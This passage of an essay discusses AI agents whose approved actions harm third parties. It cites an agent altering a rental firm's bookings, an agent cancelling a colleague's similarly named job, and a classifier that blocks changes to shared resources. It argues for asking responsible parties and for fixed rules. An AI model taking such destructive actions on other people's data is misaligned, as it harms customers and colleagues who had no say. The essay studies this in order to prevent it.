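The person who approves a command is often not the one it will hurt. PocketOS's rental firms, and the customers who came to collect their cars, had no say in what the agent did to their bookings. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the pedestrians beside it. The passenger arrives sooner and stays dry, so a car that learned only from passengers' feedback might never learn to avoid splashing pedestrians.

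The cost of harm in the rule for asking can include harm to everyone, but the chance that asking stops the action depends on the person who answers. Suppose a deletion saves the user $120 of work and has a 10% chance of costing each of 400 customers $20. The expected harm to the customers is $800. A user who considers only their own costs will approve the deletion, however clear the report is.

The agent first has to recognise that other people are involved. Yan's system labels actions by whether they affect anyone besides the user. Anthropic's classifier has rules against changing shared resources or jobs the agent didn't create. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which could belong to a colleague.

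The agent can then ask someone else. For the login records, that might be whoever is responsible for the audit. Asking them would also help if the user has a reason to want the records gone. In the PocketOS case, the agent would have asked whoever looked after the bookings about the volume.

Asking first works inside a company, where someone is usually responsible for the data. Nobody can ask every pedestrian about every puddle, so the car needs a fixed rule to slow down, and the passenger shouldn't be able to approve an exception.
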